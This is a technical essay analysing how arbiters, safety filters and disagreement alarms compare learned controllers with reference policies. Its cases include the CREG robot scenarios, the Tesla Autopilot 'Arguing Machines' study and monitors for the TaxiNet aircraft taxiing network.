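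### The reference and the answer key

CREG contains two separate sets of rules, and the results make sense only if one keeps them apart.

The answer key assigns each report an accuracy of 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability, so a report with a confidence of 0.83 from a source with a reliability of 0.8 counts as 76.4% accurate. It uses these accuracies to calculate the correct probability after every report, and further rules give one correct action per scenario.

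The reference is a simpler hand-written program that adds up the confidence behind each state and picks an action by rule. In a demonstration, a robot reported a gauge as normal with a confidence of 0.82, then as abnormal with 0.77. The program calculated the probability of "normal" as 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.77), or 51.6%, and changed its action from "monitor" to "verify". Its rules deliberately differ from the key's, and it chose the key's action in 125 of the 350 scenarios (35.7%), while Qwen did so in 21.5%.

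A more lenient test accepts any action the evidence supports, even if the answer key marks another as preferred. It accepts both "verify" and "inspect" in 300 scenarios, and only "monitor" in the other 50. The reference passed every time. Each of the four models passed in 300 of the 350 scenarios (85.7%), the same score as a model that never proposes monitoring.

### What the override counts measure

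The counts below are averages over three runs, with the shares converted to scenarios.

| Qwen's proposal | Bezerra and Yamazaki's term | Share | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference's action | Accepted | 36.3% | 127 |
| Different, and unsupported by the evidence | Correct override | 14.3% | 50 |
| Different, but supported by the evidence | Harmful override | 49.4% | 173 |

The reference policy overrode about 64% of the proposals. A proposal was accepted only when it matched the reference's action, so the final action never depended on the proposal. The final accuracy was therefore 35.7%, the same as the reference's.

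An override was called "harmful" if the reference replaced a defensible proposal. The label is misleading because nobody measured any harm. The reference's action always passed the support test too, so each "harmful" override must have swapped "verify" for "inspect" or the reverse. Overall, overriding raised the share of actions that matched the answer key from 21.5% to 35.7%.

Bezerra and Yamazaki sensibly conclude that an arbiter should override selectively, but the counts are weak evidence for this because the support test doesn't measure whether "verify" or "inspect" was the better choice. The counts do show that the comparison was too strict for the test. If the arbiter had treated the two actions as equivalent, it would have overridden only the 50 unsupported proposals, or 14% of the total.

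### The cost of a 64% override rate

A robot that overrides most of its learned controller's proposals behaves largely as its fixed reference policy would, which brings back the objection that the learned controller adds nothing. In CREG, the reference policy determined every decision, yet each one still took 1.78 seconds, presumably spent mostly on running a model that couldn't affect the outcome.

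Overriding a robot's decisions with a fixed reference policy is a poor choice if the reference is less accurate than the robot's own model, and which of them is less accurate can depend on the task. In CREG, the reference chose better actions, but Qwen may have been slightly better at estimating the objects' state. Qwen's estimates matched the answer key 83.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the reference, although the two figures may cover different stages of the scenarios.

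Which controller is more accurate can also change with the data. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-refined rules with the language model Claude Opus 4.6 at auditing claims about damaged parcels. On 993 cases from normal operation, the rules were right 79.6% of the time and the model, without any rules, 43.8%. On another 139 cases, the model was right 82.7% of the time and the rules 74.1%. An arbiter that always sided with the rules would have been more accurate than the model on the first set but less accurate on the second.

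Frequent disagreement also makes a poor alarm. If errors occur in a share b of decisions and the alarm sounds on a share a, its precision can't exceed b/a, because it can't catch more errors than there are. If unsupported proposals count as the errors in CREG, b is 14.3% and a is 63.7%, so the limit is 22.4%. The alarm reached that limit by catching all 50 unsupported proposals, but a person who checked every alarm would still find a defensible proposal almost four times out of five. That is little better than checking proposals at random, which would turn up an unsupported one 14.3% of the time.

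### Collapse into the fallback

A machine can also end up running on its fallback by accident. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) turned the behaviour of eight neural networks into rules. Each network had been trained separately to balance a pole on a moving cart. A program divided the possible states into 256 cells and recorded each network's actions in each cell. An action became a rule if the network had taken it at least eight times in that cell and its share of the actions recorded there met a set minimum, the confidence threshold.

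The combined policy looks up the current cell in all eight rule banks and applies the most confident rule. If no bank has a rule for that cell, the policy uses the average of the networks' outputs. A missing rule, not a disagreement, triggers the switch to the networks.

In an early pilot, Liu set the threshold at 0.90. So few rules qualified that the combined policy used its fallback on every held-out decision, so its score reflected only the fallback. Liu therefore lowered the threshold to 0.70, where the rules covered 98.3% of decisions. Liu tried only these two settings, so 0.70 may not be the best one.

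But the combined policy then scored only 206 out of 500, while the averaged networks scored 500 on their own, so a policy that always deferred to them would have done much better. The collapse at 0.90 was bad because it was hidden, not necessarily because the machine performed worse.

Liu's explanation distinguishes between coverage, agreement and correctness. Coverage is the share of decisions for which a rule exists. Agreement is the share on which two policies choose the same action. Correctness is how good the action is, which the score measures.

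When Liu made the networks follow their own rules during training, average coverage rose from 48% to 76%, but the networks' agreement with the rules on covered states fell from 89% to 68%. Both changes occurred in all eight networks.

Networks with similar rules can still behave differently. Two of the networks shared 58% of their combined rules, and their rules matched in all 77 cells that both rule banks covered. But on 10,000 new states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match. One likely reason is that each cell contains many different states, and a single rule hides how a network's actions vary among them.

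In a second task, swinging up a two-part arm, high coverage did not ensure correct decisions. Rules that Liu derived from the networks' partly random training actions covered 95.7% of decisions but scored −443, where the lowest possible score is −500. Rules derived from the networks' highest-rated actions covered 95.4% and scored −142.

The arm's fallback was weak, and with the original rules, the banks recommended conflicting actions on 89% of decisions. Sending every conflict to the fallback scored −500, the same as using the fallback alone, while choosing at random among the conflicting rules scored −187.

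### When frequent overrides are justified

A high override rate can also mean that the arbiter is working as intended. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) combines a pilot's commands with automatic assistance and a safety filter. When the assistance was faulty, the filter was active 67 to 100% of the time. Without the filter, the faults made tracking errors 8 to 77% larger than the pilot's alone. With it, the errors stayed within 14% of the pilot's.

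The supervisor in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) intervened far less often, on 1.6% of control steps during learning, and there were no collisions in 2,304 episodes. Both supervisors appear to have worked well at very different intervention rates, so the rate needs to be read alongside other measurements.

### What to log

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of decisions on which the arbiter replaces the learned output |
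| Justified overrides | Share of decisions on which the learned output was unacceptable and the replacement was better |
| Harmful overrides | Share of decisions on which the learned output was acceptable and the replacement was worse |
| Time in fallback | Share of operating time during which the fallback controls the machine |

These definitions are stricter than CREG's because they also depend on how good the replacement action is. Replacing an action with an equally good one counts as neither justified nor harmful. For a moving machine, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) offers a more exact test, in which the filter should override a command only when a safe sequence of later commands is unlikely to exist.

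Time in fallback needs its own entry because a single override can last many steps. If one decision in 100 triggers the fallback and each trigger keeps it active for 30 steps, the trigger rate is 1%, but the machine spends about 30% of its time in fallback.

Frequent overrides can keep a robot from completing its task. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a narrow hallway that had to dodge a moving obstacle by retreating into a side pocket. They compared three filters, all of which kept the robot safe. The robot reached its goal with the filter that left the main controller's command unchanged on 87.5% of steps. With the other two, which left the command unchanged on 55.3% and 28.8% of steps, it kept retreating and never arrived. In a highway test, the same two filters commanded lane changes even though the car's own lane was clear.

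Liu also recommends recording the reason for each decision: the rules agreed, only one bank had a rule, the rules conflicted, or no rule existed. A conflict needs a different repair from a missing rule, even if both lead to the fallback.

### Finding the side to repair

To find out which side is at fault, someone has to label a random sample of disagreements, judging each output separately.

| Verdict on a disagreement | Likely repair |
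|---|---|
| Only the reference was right | Retrain the learned controller on such cases |
| Only the learned controller was right | Correct or extend the reference's rules |
| Both were acceptable | Widen the tolerance or compare something less detailed |
| Both were wrong | Check the sensors and the shared assumptions, then repair both |

In CREG, the support test puts 50 disagreements in the top row and 173 in the third row. Most of the repair should therefore be made to the comparison.

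Suppose a learned controller disagrees with the fixed policy on 64% of decisions, and reviewers label 200 of these disagreements. They find that only the fixed policy was right in 80 cases, only the learned controller in 30, both in 70 and neither in 20. The two are equally accurate when they agree, so the fixed policy is more accurate overall by 0.64 × (80 − 30)/200, or 16 percentage points, give or take about 6. The learned controller needs more work, but the 30 cases where only it was right still point to rules worth fixing.

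*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) shows that when only disagreements are labelled, the number of labels needed is proportional to the disagreement rate. At a rate of 1%, the comparison needs about a hundredth as many labels as it would if every decision were labelled. At 64% it still needs about two thirds, so diagnosis also requires many labels when disagreement is frequent.

Grouping the labelled errors by cause also saves work. Zha and colleagues sort them into missing rules, wrong rules and conflicting rules, then check each fix against earlier cases. In one round, six errors had only two causes, and two fixes resolved four of the errors. One cause was that the company's software showed a parcel's current liability code, which an auditor might have just changed, instead of the original code.

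Ideally, reviewers should label cases without seeing either controller's output. Zha and colleagues warn that their auditors saw the machine's answer first, which may have biased them towards it and inflated the machine's measured accuracy.

Some of the decisions on which the controllers agree need labels too. In medicine, researchers sometimes compare two imperfect tests and give a third test only to patients whose results differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts generally advise against this because it gives biased estimates. If two controllers agree on 360 of 1,000 decisions and are both wrong on 36 of those, counting every agreement as correct overstates each controller's accuracy by 3.6 points. The difference between their accuracies stays the same, so the estimates can still be used to rank them.

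*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) points out that checking only the decisions on which two alarms disagree may not show which has the higher F1, a score that combines an alarm's precision with the share of errors it catches. Suppose alarms A and B both sound on 10 decisions, and A alone sounds on 10 others, 4 of which are real errors. There are no errors outside these 20 decisions. If all 10 shared alarms are real errors, B has the higher F1, 0.83 against 0.82. If only 5 are, A has the higher F1, 0.62 against 0.53.

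Labelled agreements can also show that a reference is out of date. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a vehicle with a shield, a program that replaces a learned command if the next state would be unsafe. The shield calculates braking distance as mv²/(2F), where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. If worn brakes cut F from 2 to 0.5, the true distance is four times what the shield calculates. The shield then lets dangerous commands through, and the vehicle collided in such tests.

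Updating F in the shield eliminated the collisions but made overrides more frequent. An engineer watching only the override rate might have blamed the learned controller, which had not changed. Retraining the controller afterwards made little difference in many of the settings Stolz and colleagues tested.

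## A second steering network compared with Tesla Autopilot

A second controller can be useful even if it never steers the car. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) ran one alongside Tesla's Autopilot, which did the steering, and warned the driver when the two disagreed. Both systems are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any warning triggered by disagreement between two controllers.

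The first system was the original Autopilot, which used camera perception from Mobileye. The second was a neural network that turned video from a forward camera into a steering angle. Neither was a rule-based reference. Autopilot's code was proprietary, so the researchers treated it as a black box and described the comparison as one between machine learning models. Nobody could show that either system would bring the car back to its path after a small deviation, as the bound on an agreement rule requires, so agreement between them guaranteed nothing about where the car would go. The objection that the second controller makes the first redundant doesn't apply here, because only one of them steered.

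The two systems were also less independent than the design calls for, since the second is supposed to learn the task without any interaction with the first. The network was trained on 420 hours of driving by 16 Teslas with Autopilot engaged, so it learned to reproduce Autopilot's steering. If Autopilot habitually cut a certain kind of bend too close, the network would probably learn to do the same, and no alarm would sound. A disagreement shows that the network failed to predict Autopilot's steering, which may be because the scene is unusual, Autopilot is making a mistake, or the network predicts poorly.

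### From two steering angles to an alarm

The network received three images, each showing how the view had changed over a third of the past second. This format gave the smallest steering error of the five the researchers tried. Because most driving is straight ahead, they also selected about 100,000 training frames with a balanced mix of steering angles.

The alarm works as follows:

1. Limit both steering angles to 10 degrees either way, so that 14 degrees counts as 10.
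2. Divide each by 10, which puts it between −1 and 1.
3. Take the difference between the two at each video frame and add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
4. Raise the alarm if the sum passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 10.

The largest possible sum is 60, when one system steers fully left and the other fully right for a whole second. A threshold of 10 corresponds to an average gap of 3.3 degrees over the second. It sets both how large a gap must be and how long it must last, so a steady gap of 7 degrees reaches the threshold after 15 frames, or half a second, while a steady gap of 3 degrees never does.

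Limiting the angles hides some disagreements. If Autopilot steers 12 degrees and the network 40, both count as 10 and the difference is zero. This hardly matters on a motorway, where steering angles are small, but it could matter on a tight ramp. It is also unclear from the published description whether the differences are absolute values. If they are not, a difference to the left followed by an equal difference to the right would cancel out.

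### What the 90.4% measures

Fridman and colleagues tested the score on 6,500 disengagements, moments when Autopilot stopped steering because the driver took over or the system handed back control. They counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the one second after it as a disengagement period. They sampled windows evenly from these periods and from the rest of the driving, and checked whether the score distinguished the two. At a threshold of 10, the average of the two error rates (false alarms in ordinary driving and missed disengagement periods) was 0.096, the lowest they found.

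The paper's headline figure of 90.4% is 1 minus 0.096, and the paper describes it in two ways. According to the abstract, the system predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. In the body, 90.4% is the score's accuracy in predicting, from any one second of driving, whether a disengagement will follow within five seconds. The body also mentions no selection by annotators and treats all 6,500 disengagements as difficult scenes. The body's description fits the test better, but it overstates how far the score predicts future disengagements, because a sixth of each disengagement period comes after the event.

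That last second is a problem because the driver may already be steering. The researchers' in-car version used the car's current steering angle as Autopilot's output. If the test used the same signal, some of the measured disagreement was between the network and the driver.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of difficulty. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 disengagements from 364 drivers using various assistance systems. About 60% coincided with a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign, and in most of those cases the driver probably wanted to do something the system couldn't. If the Autopilot drivers were similar, and the score really caught 90.4% of disengagements, it must have caught at least 84% of those at turns, lane changes and stops. It would then be responding to something other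 than Autopilot's failures, perhaps the layout of junctions or the driver's steering.

The California DMV has reached a similar view of disengagements. In 2026 it stopped requiring companies that test self-driving cars to report every one because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, such reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably.

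### One correct alarm in five

An even sample of windows makes disengagements look far more common than they are. Let b be the share of driving time that falls in disengagement periods, h the share of those periods in which the alarm sounds, and f the share of ordinary driving in which it sounds. Then

precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f).

If all 6,500 disengagements happened within the 420 hours and their six-second periods don't overlap, the periods total 10.8 hours, so b is 2.6%. With both error rates at 9.6%, h is 0.904 and f is 0.096. The alarm then sounds correctly in 2.3% of driving time and falsely in 9.4%, so its precision is 20%. False alarms would total about 340 seconds per hour of driving, probably in clusters.

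Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was for the collision-avoidance networks. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 97.4% of the time on the same roads, compared with 90.4% for the score.

The estimate depends on assumptions that the paper doesn't settle. The paper gives only the average of the two error rates. A false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 14.2% would have the same average and give a precision of 31%, while swapping the two rates would give 15%. The record may also be longer than 420 hours, since that length would mean Autopilot disengaged every four minutes, which seems frequent. Spreading the same disengagements over 840 hours would lower the precision to 11%, and over 4,200 hours to 2.4%.

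Raising the threshold would help, but it would also cause more misses. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, false alarms would have to fall from 9.6% of ordinary driving to 2.4%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) explains that even a sensitive warning with a low false-alarm rate is usually wrong when it sounds, because collisions are rare. Disengagements are much more common than collisions, so an alarm for collisions would do even worse.

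### Shared errors in two image classifiers

The driving test had no independent record of the correct steering, so it can't show how often both systems were wrong together. The same paper includes a second experiment with labeled images, where shared errors can be counted. The researchers gave two mid-2010s networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 named the wrong category for 25.2% of the images and VGG-16 for 29.0%. Their answers differed on 23.3%.

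Fridman and colleagues then assumed that a person would label every disputed image correctly. Under that assumption, the error fell from 25.2% to 10.7%. Sending the person the same number of randomly chosen images would have reduced it only to 19.3%, so disagreement was useful for choosing which images to send. But all the remaining errors were on images where the networks agreed. They agreed on 76.7% of the images, so about one in seven of their agreed answers was wrong (10.7 / 76.7 = 14%).

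The published rates are enough to calculate how often each of the five possible outcomes occurs. The right-hand column shows how often each would occur if the networks' errors were independent and each wrong answer were a random pick from the other 999 categories.

| Outcome | Measured | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66.0% | 53.1% |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Only VGG-16 right | 5.0% | 17.9% |
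| Both wrong, different answers | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10.7% | less than 0.01% |

Both networks were wrong on 20.2% of the images, nearly three times the 7.3% expected if their errors were independent. When ResNet-50 was wrong, VGG-16 was also wrong in 80% of cases. Some images were harder for both networks, just as some inputs were harder for all the student programs of the 1980s. When both networks were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, because wrong answers are far from random. For example, two networks that misclassify a photograph of a wolf are both likely to answer "husky".

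If the two networks had been independent, they would have disagreed on 47% of the images, about twice the measured rate. The paper presents as surprising how differently two similar networks trained on the same data fail. The same figures also support a more pessimistic interpretation, that the networks disagreed fairly rarely partly because they shared so many mistakes.

The abstract's claim that disagreement plus human help can improve accuracy "arbitrarily" is too strong for this experiment. Even a person who makes no mistakes can't get the error below 10.7% without also checking images on which the networks agree. With steering angles, one can lower the threshold until every moment counts as a disagreement, but then the person does all the driving.

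It is unclear how far the 14% figure applies to steering. A network that learned from Autopilot may share more errors with Autopilot than two classifiers that learned from the same correct labels share with each other. There are also fewer ways to be wrong in steering than in choosing among 1,000 categories, so two wrong angles can be close together by chance.

### The driver as fallback

Drivers need time to take over when the alarm sounds. Fridman and colleagues installed their system in a Tesla Model S, with a 23-inch screen above the centre console that showed the steering commands and a written warning. The delay between camera and screen was under 0.2 seconds. They report that the system appeared to work reliably in a demonstration during the evening rush hour and helped warn of difficult situations several times, but they didn't measure how drivers responded.

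Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. After a request, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make their first deliberate input in 520 cases from the literature, and 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases from vehicle manufacturers. A disagreement of 7 degrees takes half a second to trigger the alarm, which takes up to 0.2 seconds more to reach the screen. With the slower average, the driver responds about 3.4 seconds after the disagreement begins, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 103 metres in that time. With the faster average, it travels 55 metres. Autopilot drivers are supposed to be watching the road, so they may respond faster than many drivers in the review, who could be doing something else. But some drivers respond much more slowly than the averages.

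The 90.4% figure doesn't show whether the alarm gives the driver enough time to react. A window half a second before the disengagement counts as much as one five seconds before, but a driver could use only the earlier one. Reporting the hit rate at each interval before the disengagement would make such an alarm comparable with others.

Taking over doesn't immediately remove the danger. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower value in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover. A warning therefore has to leave time for braking as well as for the driver's reaction.

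But an earlier warning isn't always better. Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm because nothing on the road looks wrong yet.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), students monitored a simulated chemical plant with alarms of different precision, the share of alarms that are real. When the students couldn't check whether an alarm was real, they responded to about 16% of alarms with a precision of 0.1. Of the 35 people whose alarms had a precision of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. The Autopilot alarm's estimated precision is 0.2, well within that range.

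When the students could check each alarm against other data, almost none of them ignored the alarms, even at a precision of 0.1. But each check took about eight seconds. A driver can glance at the road much faster, but may not see the problem. For example, when Autopilot is about to follow a false lane marking, the car is still in the middle of its lane. The screen with both steering commands might explain the alarm better, but looking at it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

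Explanations seem to affect whether drivers obey takeover requests. In a simulator study, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023), drivers who had to ask for information followed fewer requests when the system was 67% accurate than when it was always right. When the system explained what was happening and why without being asked, accuracy made no difference to how often drivers complied. This could be dangerous, because drivers may also obey false alarms. Drivers may forgive occasional failures. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that trust dropped immediately after an automation failure but later recovered fully. Trust has less chance to recover when an alarm is wrong several times an hour.

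### Later comparisons with a second driver

Predicting the disagreement is one way to compensate for the driver's slow response. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) compared a driving network's steering and speed with a human driver's on recorded trips, and marked a failure wherever either gap reached a set limit. They then trained another network to predict from video and recent driving whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. Like SafeDAgger's classifier, this network needs no second driver after training. Two seconds is still less than the average of 2.72 seconds that drivers in the literature needed to respond.

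Wang and Zhou (2026) use a formula as the second driver. They fitted it to 822 cases in which a person braked behind another vehicle after taking over, so it describes how people typically brake. It has four adjustable parameters, which makes it much closer to a rule-based reference than a neural network is. Its main input is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. To check the assistance system, they start from the car's actual state one second ago, use the formula to simulate that second of driving behind the same vehicle, and compare the simulated looming with the actual looming. If the actual looming is higher, the assistance system braked less than a person probably would have.

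For example, if a car is closing at 3 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, its looming is 0.10 per second. If the formula would have reduced this to 0.08, the excess is 0.02. Each excess of 0.01 was associated with about 20% higher odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter-second, so an excess of 0.02 corresponds to about 45% higher odds.

But the comparison added little to simpler measurements. Wang and Zhou report how often their statistical model gives a higher risk to a moment just before a disengagement than to another moment. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.756 with speed, looming and similar measurements, and 0.765 with the excess added. They also note that a flexible model of the car's recent motion can capture much of the same information. Fridman and colleagues had no such baseline, so it is hard to know how much of their result a simple measure,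 such as the sharpness of the bend, would have achieved without the disagreement.

Wang and Zhou also do not give a rate of false alarms per hour because, as they point out, that requires continuous driving, and their data consist of selected episodes. The Autopilot study does not give this rate either.

Researchers have also compared simulators rather than drivers. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same road in several simulators. On one road, the car left its lane in two simulators but not in a third. Their method searches for roads on which the simulators agree that the software fails, and treats disagreements as likely simulator faults. About 70% of the failures it found also occurred in all three simulators, compared with 47% when the search used only one. Agreement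 is the useful signal here, although a flaw shared by all the simulators would still be mistaken for a software failure.

### Silent comparison to collect hard cases

Fridman and colleagues also wanted to use their score to find difficult scenes to add to the training data, and it looks much better suited to this than to warning the driver. Under the assumptions above, it flags about 49 of the 420 hours of driving (11.7%), and these contain 9.8 of the 10.8 hours of disengagement periods. An engineer could therefore discard 88% of the recordings and keep 90% of the periods of interest. Four in five flagged windows would still be ordinary driving. They would take up storage and labelling time, but they wouldn't reduce a driver's trust, and there is no deadline for responding to them.

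Tesla was already planning a similar comparison. In October 2016 it introduced new Autopilot hardware that would at first run in "shadow mode". The Verge's *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016) explained that the software takes no action but records when it would have acted, so the company can count its false positives and false negatives. A letter to California's regulator, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, described a fleet of hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and a comparison of the features running in shadow mode with both the existing Autopilot and human driving.

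Silent comparison has the same limitation as imitation learning from recordings. The silent program never steers, so a recording shows its first wrong command but not what it would have done next. Unlike an arbiter, which has to choose between two planned paths, silent comparison can let a person decide later, from the recording, which command was right.

By 2026 the main concern had shifted to choosing what to record. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) argues that a car should make this choice itself while driving, because common scenes fill most recordings and transmitting everything is too expensive. It classes shadow mode as an error-based trigger, which reacts to a deviation between expected and observed behaviour. Such a trigger evaluates each moment separately, so if the silent program goes wrong at the same badly marked exit every day, a thousand cars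 may each send a nearly identical clip. Reis and colleagues therefore also want triggers that compare a new scene with the data already collected and favour scenes the data lacks.

The recordings also need sorting afterwards. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou, some of which happened only because the safety driver casually stepped in. Its program works back from each disengagement, looking for a moment when a nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian moved in a way that the driving policy had rarely met in training. If it finds none, it discards the case. Otherwise it rebuilds the scene in simulation, varies how the others behave, and retrains the policy there. This filter would also discard a disengagement in which everyone else behaved normally and the policy drove badly.

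## Taxiing an aircraft by camera: checking a network against other sensors

Autopilot and the network that ran beside it both relied on forward cameras, so one misleading lane marking could fool both. An aircraft also carries satellite and inertial sensors, which don't depend on the camera. Researchers have used these sensors to check TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

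TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using a camera on the right wing. A neural network estimates two values from each image, the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a network with 24 layers.

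A short hand-written formula sets the steering. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) studies a version that adds 0.74 times the cross-track error in metres to 0.44 times the heading error in degrees, and steers against the sum. If the aircraft is 2 metres right of the centreline and points straight ahead, the sum is 1.48 and the aircraft turns left.

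The formula cannot correct a wrong estimate. Suppose the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right. The controller stops correcting only when both estimates are zero, which happens when the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centreline. Boeing's limit is 1.5 metres, so the aircraft exceeds it while the network still places it on the centreline.

### Light, shadow and paint

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, looked for such errors in a flight simulator. They ran TaxiNet in about 4,000 30-second simulations, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It succeeded in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

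TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off where a second runway crossed the first, because the crossing hid the centreline and edge markings. Its poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the image at those hours. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared.

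They also repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate. The controller met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all of these failures. Retraining the network on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but this version still handled the runway crossing badly.

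### A detector that judges single images

Chakraborty and colleagues searched for failures by reachability analysis, which works backwards from the runway's edge. Let l(x) be the distance to the edge from state x, counted as negative off the runway, and let V(x) be the smallest such distance over the next ten seconds. In simplified form,

V(x) = min{ l(x), V(next state) }.

If V(x) is zero or less, an aircraft starting from state x will leave the runway. Calculating V requires only the steering command at each state, because the calculation links each state to the next. Chakraborty and colleagues collected about a million simulator images and trained a neural network to approximate V, which took about 15 hours. They estimate that simulating a full run from each state would have taken 70 days.

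The resulting map of unsafe states revealed another visual error. In the morning, TaxiNet sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the edge. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point. Elsewhere, darkness hid the centreline and caused a failure that didn't happen in the morning.

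They then used the map to train a failure detector, a second network that classifies each camera image as safe or unsafe. They trained it on 240,000 images of three runways, taken in the morning and at night. An image counted as unsafe if the aircraft would leave the runway from that position under TaxiNet's control. They used 40,000 more images to set the alarm threshold, aiming to catch at least 99.5% of the unsafe ones.

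On evening images from five runways, two of them new to it, the detector caught 99.2% of the unsafe images and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. At San Francisco, one of the new runways, it classified only 70 to 72% of images correctly, mostly because of false alarms. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, since none of the training runways had yellow lines.

This detector judges the image alone. It never compares TaxiNet's estimate with another estimate of the aircraft's position.

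Chakraborty and colleagues tested one alarm based on disagreement, which applied the doubt rule from robot training to five versions of TaxiNet. All five were confidently wrong in some unsafe states, and they disagreed in some safe states near the centre.

Comparing TaxiNet's position estimate with a second sensor's, even a perfect one, detects faulty perception better than it predicts accidents. The researchers also labelled images by the size of TaxiNet's error, measured against the true position. Some large errors did no harm because the aircraft recovered later, while some smaller ones led it off the runway.

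### Two fallbacks

When the detector raises an alarm, one fallback is to feed a GPS position and heading into the same steering formula. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to the true values. Their plot shows a much smaller set of unsafe states, but they give no percentage. Real GPS errors can also persist for many seconds, and the formula would then steer the aircraft off course, just as it does with a biased camera estimate.

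The other fallback cuts the speed by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image. It reduced the unsafe share of starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. Running the detector slowed the system from 33 to 25 images per second, so at the normal taxiing speed of 5 metres per second the aircraft travels 20 centimetres between images instead of 15.

At 25 flagged images per second, the aircraft loses only 0.25 metres per second each second, so it needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline and doesn't turn, it moves 8.7 metres sideways in that distance. Part of the measured improvement may also come from the time limit. If the researchers again looked only ten seconds ahead, a slower aircraft that leaves the runway after 12 seconds would count as safe.

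### Other sensors as monitors

A team at Collins Aerospace gave the aircraft independent estimates of its position. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without a neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or has the larger expected error.
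- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and serves if both of the others are unavailable.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. Another program uses that monitor's position estimate, and a prediction of where the aircraft would stop, to choose between continuing at normal speed, slowing down and stopping. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed.

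This is closer to the Simplex architecture than to an agreement rule. The speed command depends on the aircraft's position, so a network error does not trigger a response until it has moved the aircraft. That avoids alarms over harmless errors, but comparing the network directly with GPS could give an earlier warning.

To test the monitors, the team trained two poor networks, one only on morning images and the other only on afternoon images. The first had to steer at four in the afternoon and the second at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs and gives no success rate or count of needless stops, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how reliably.

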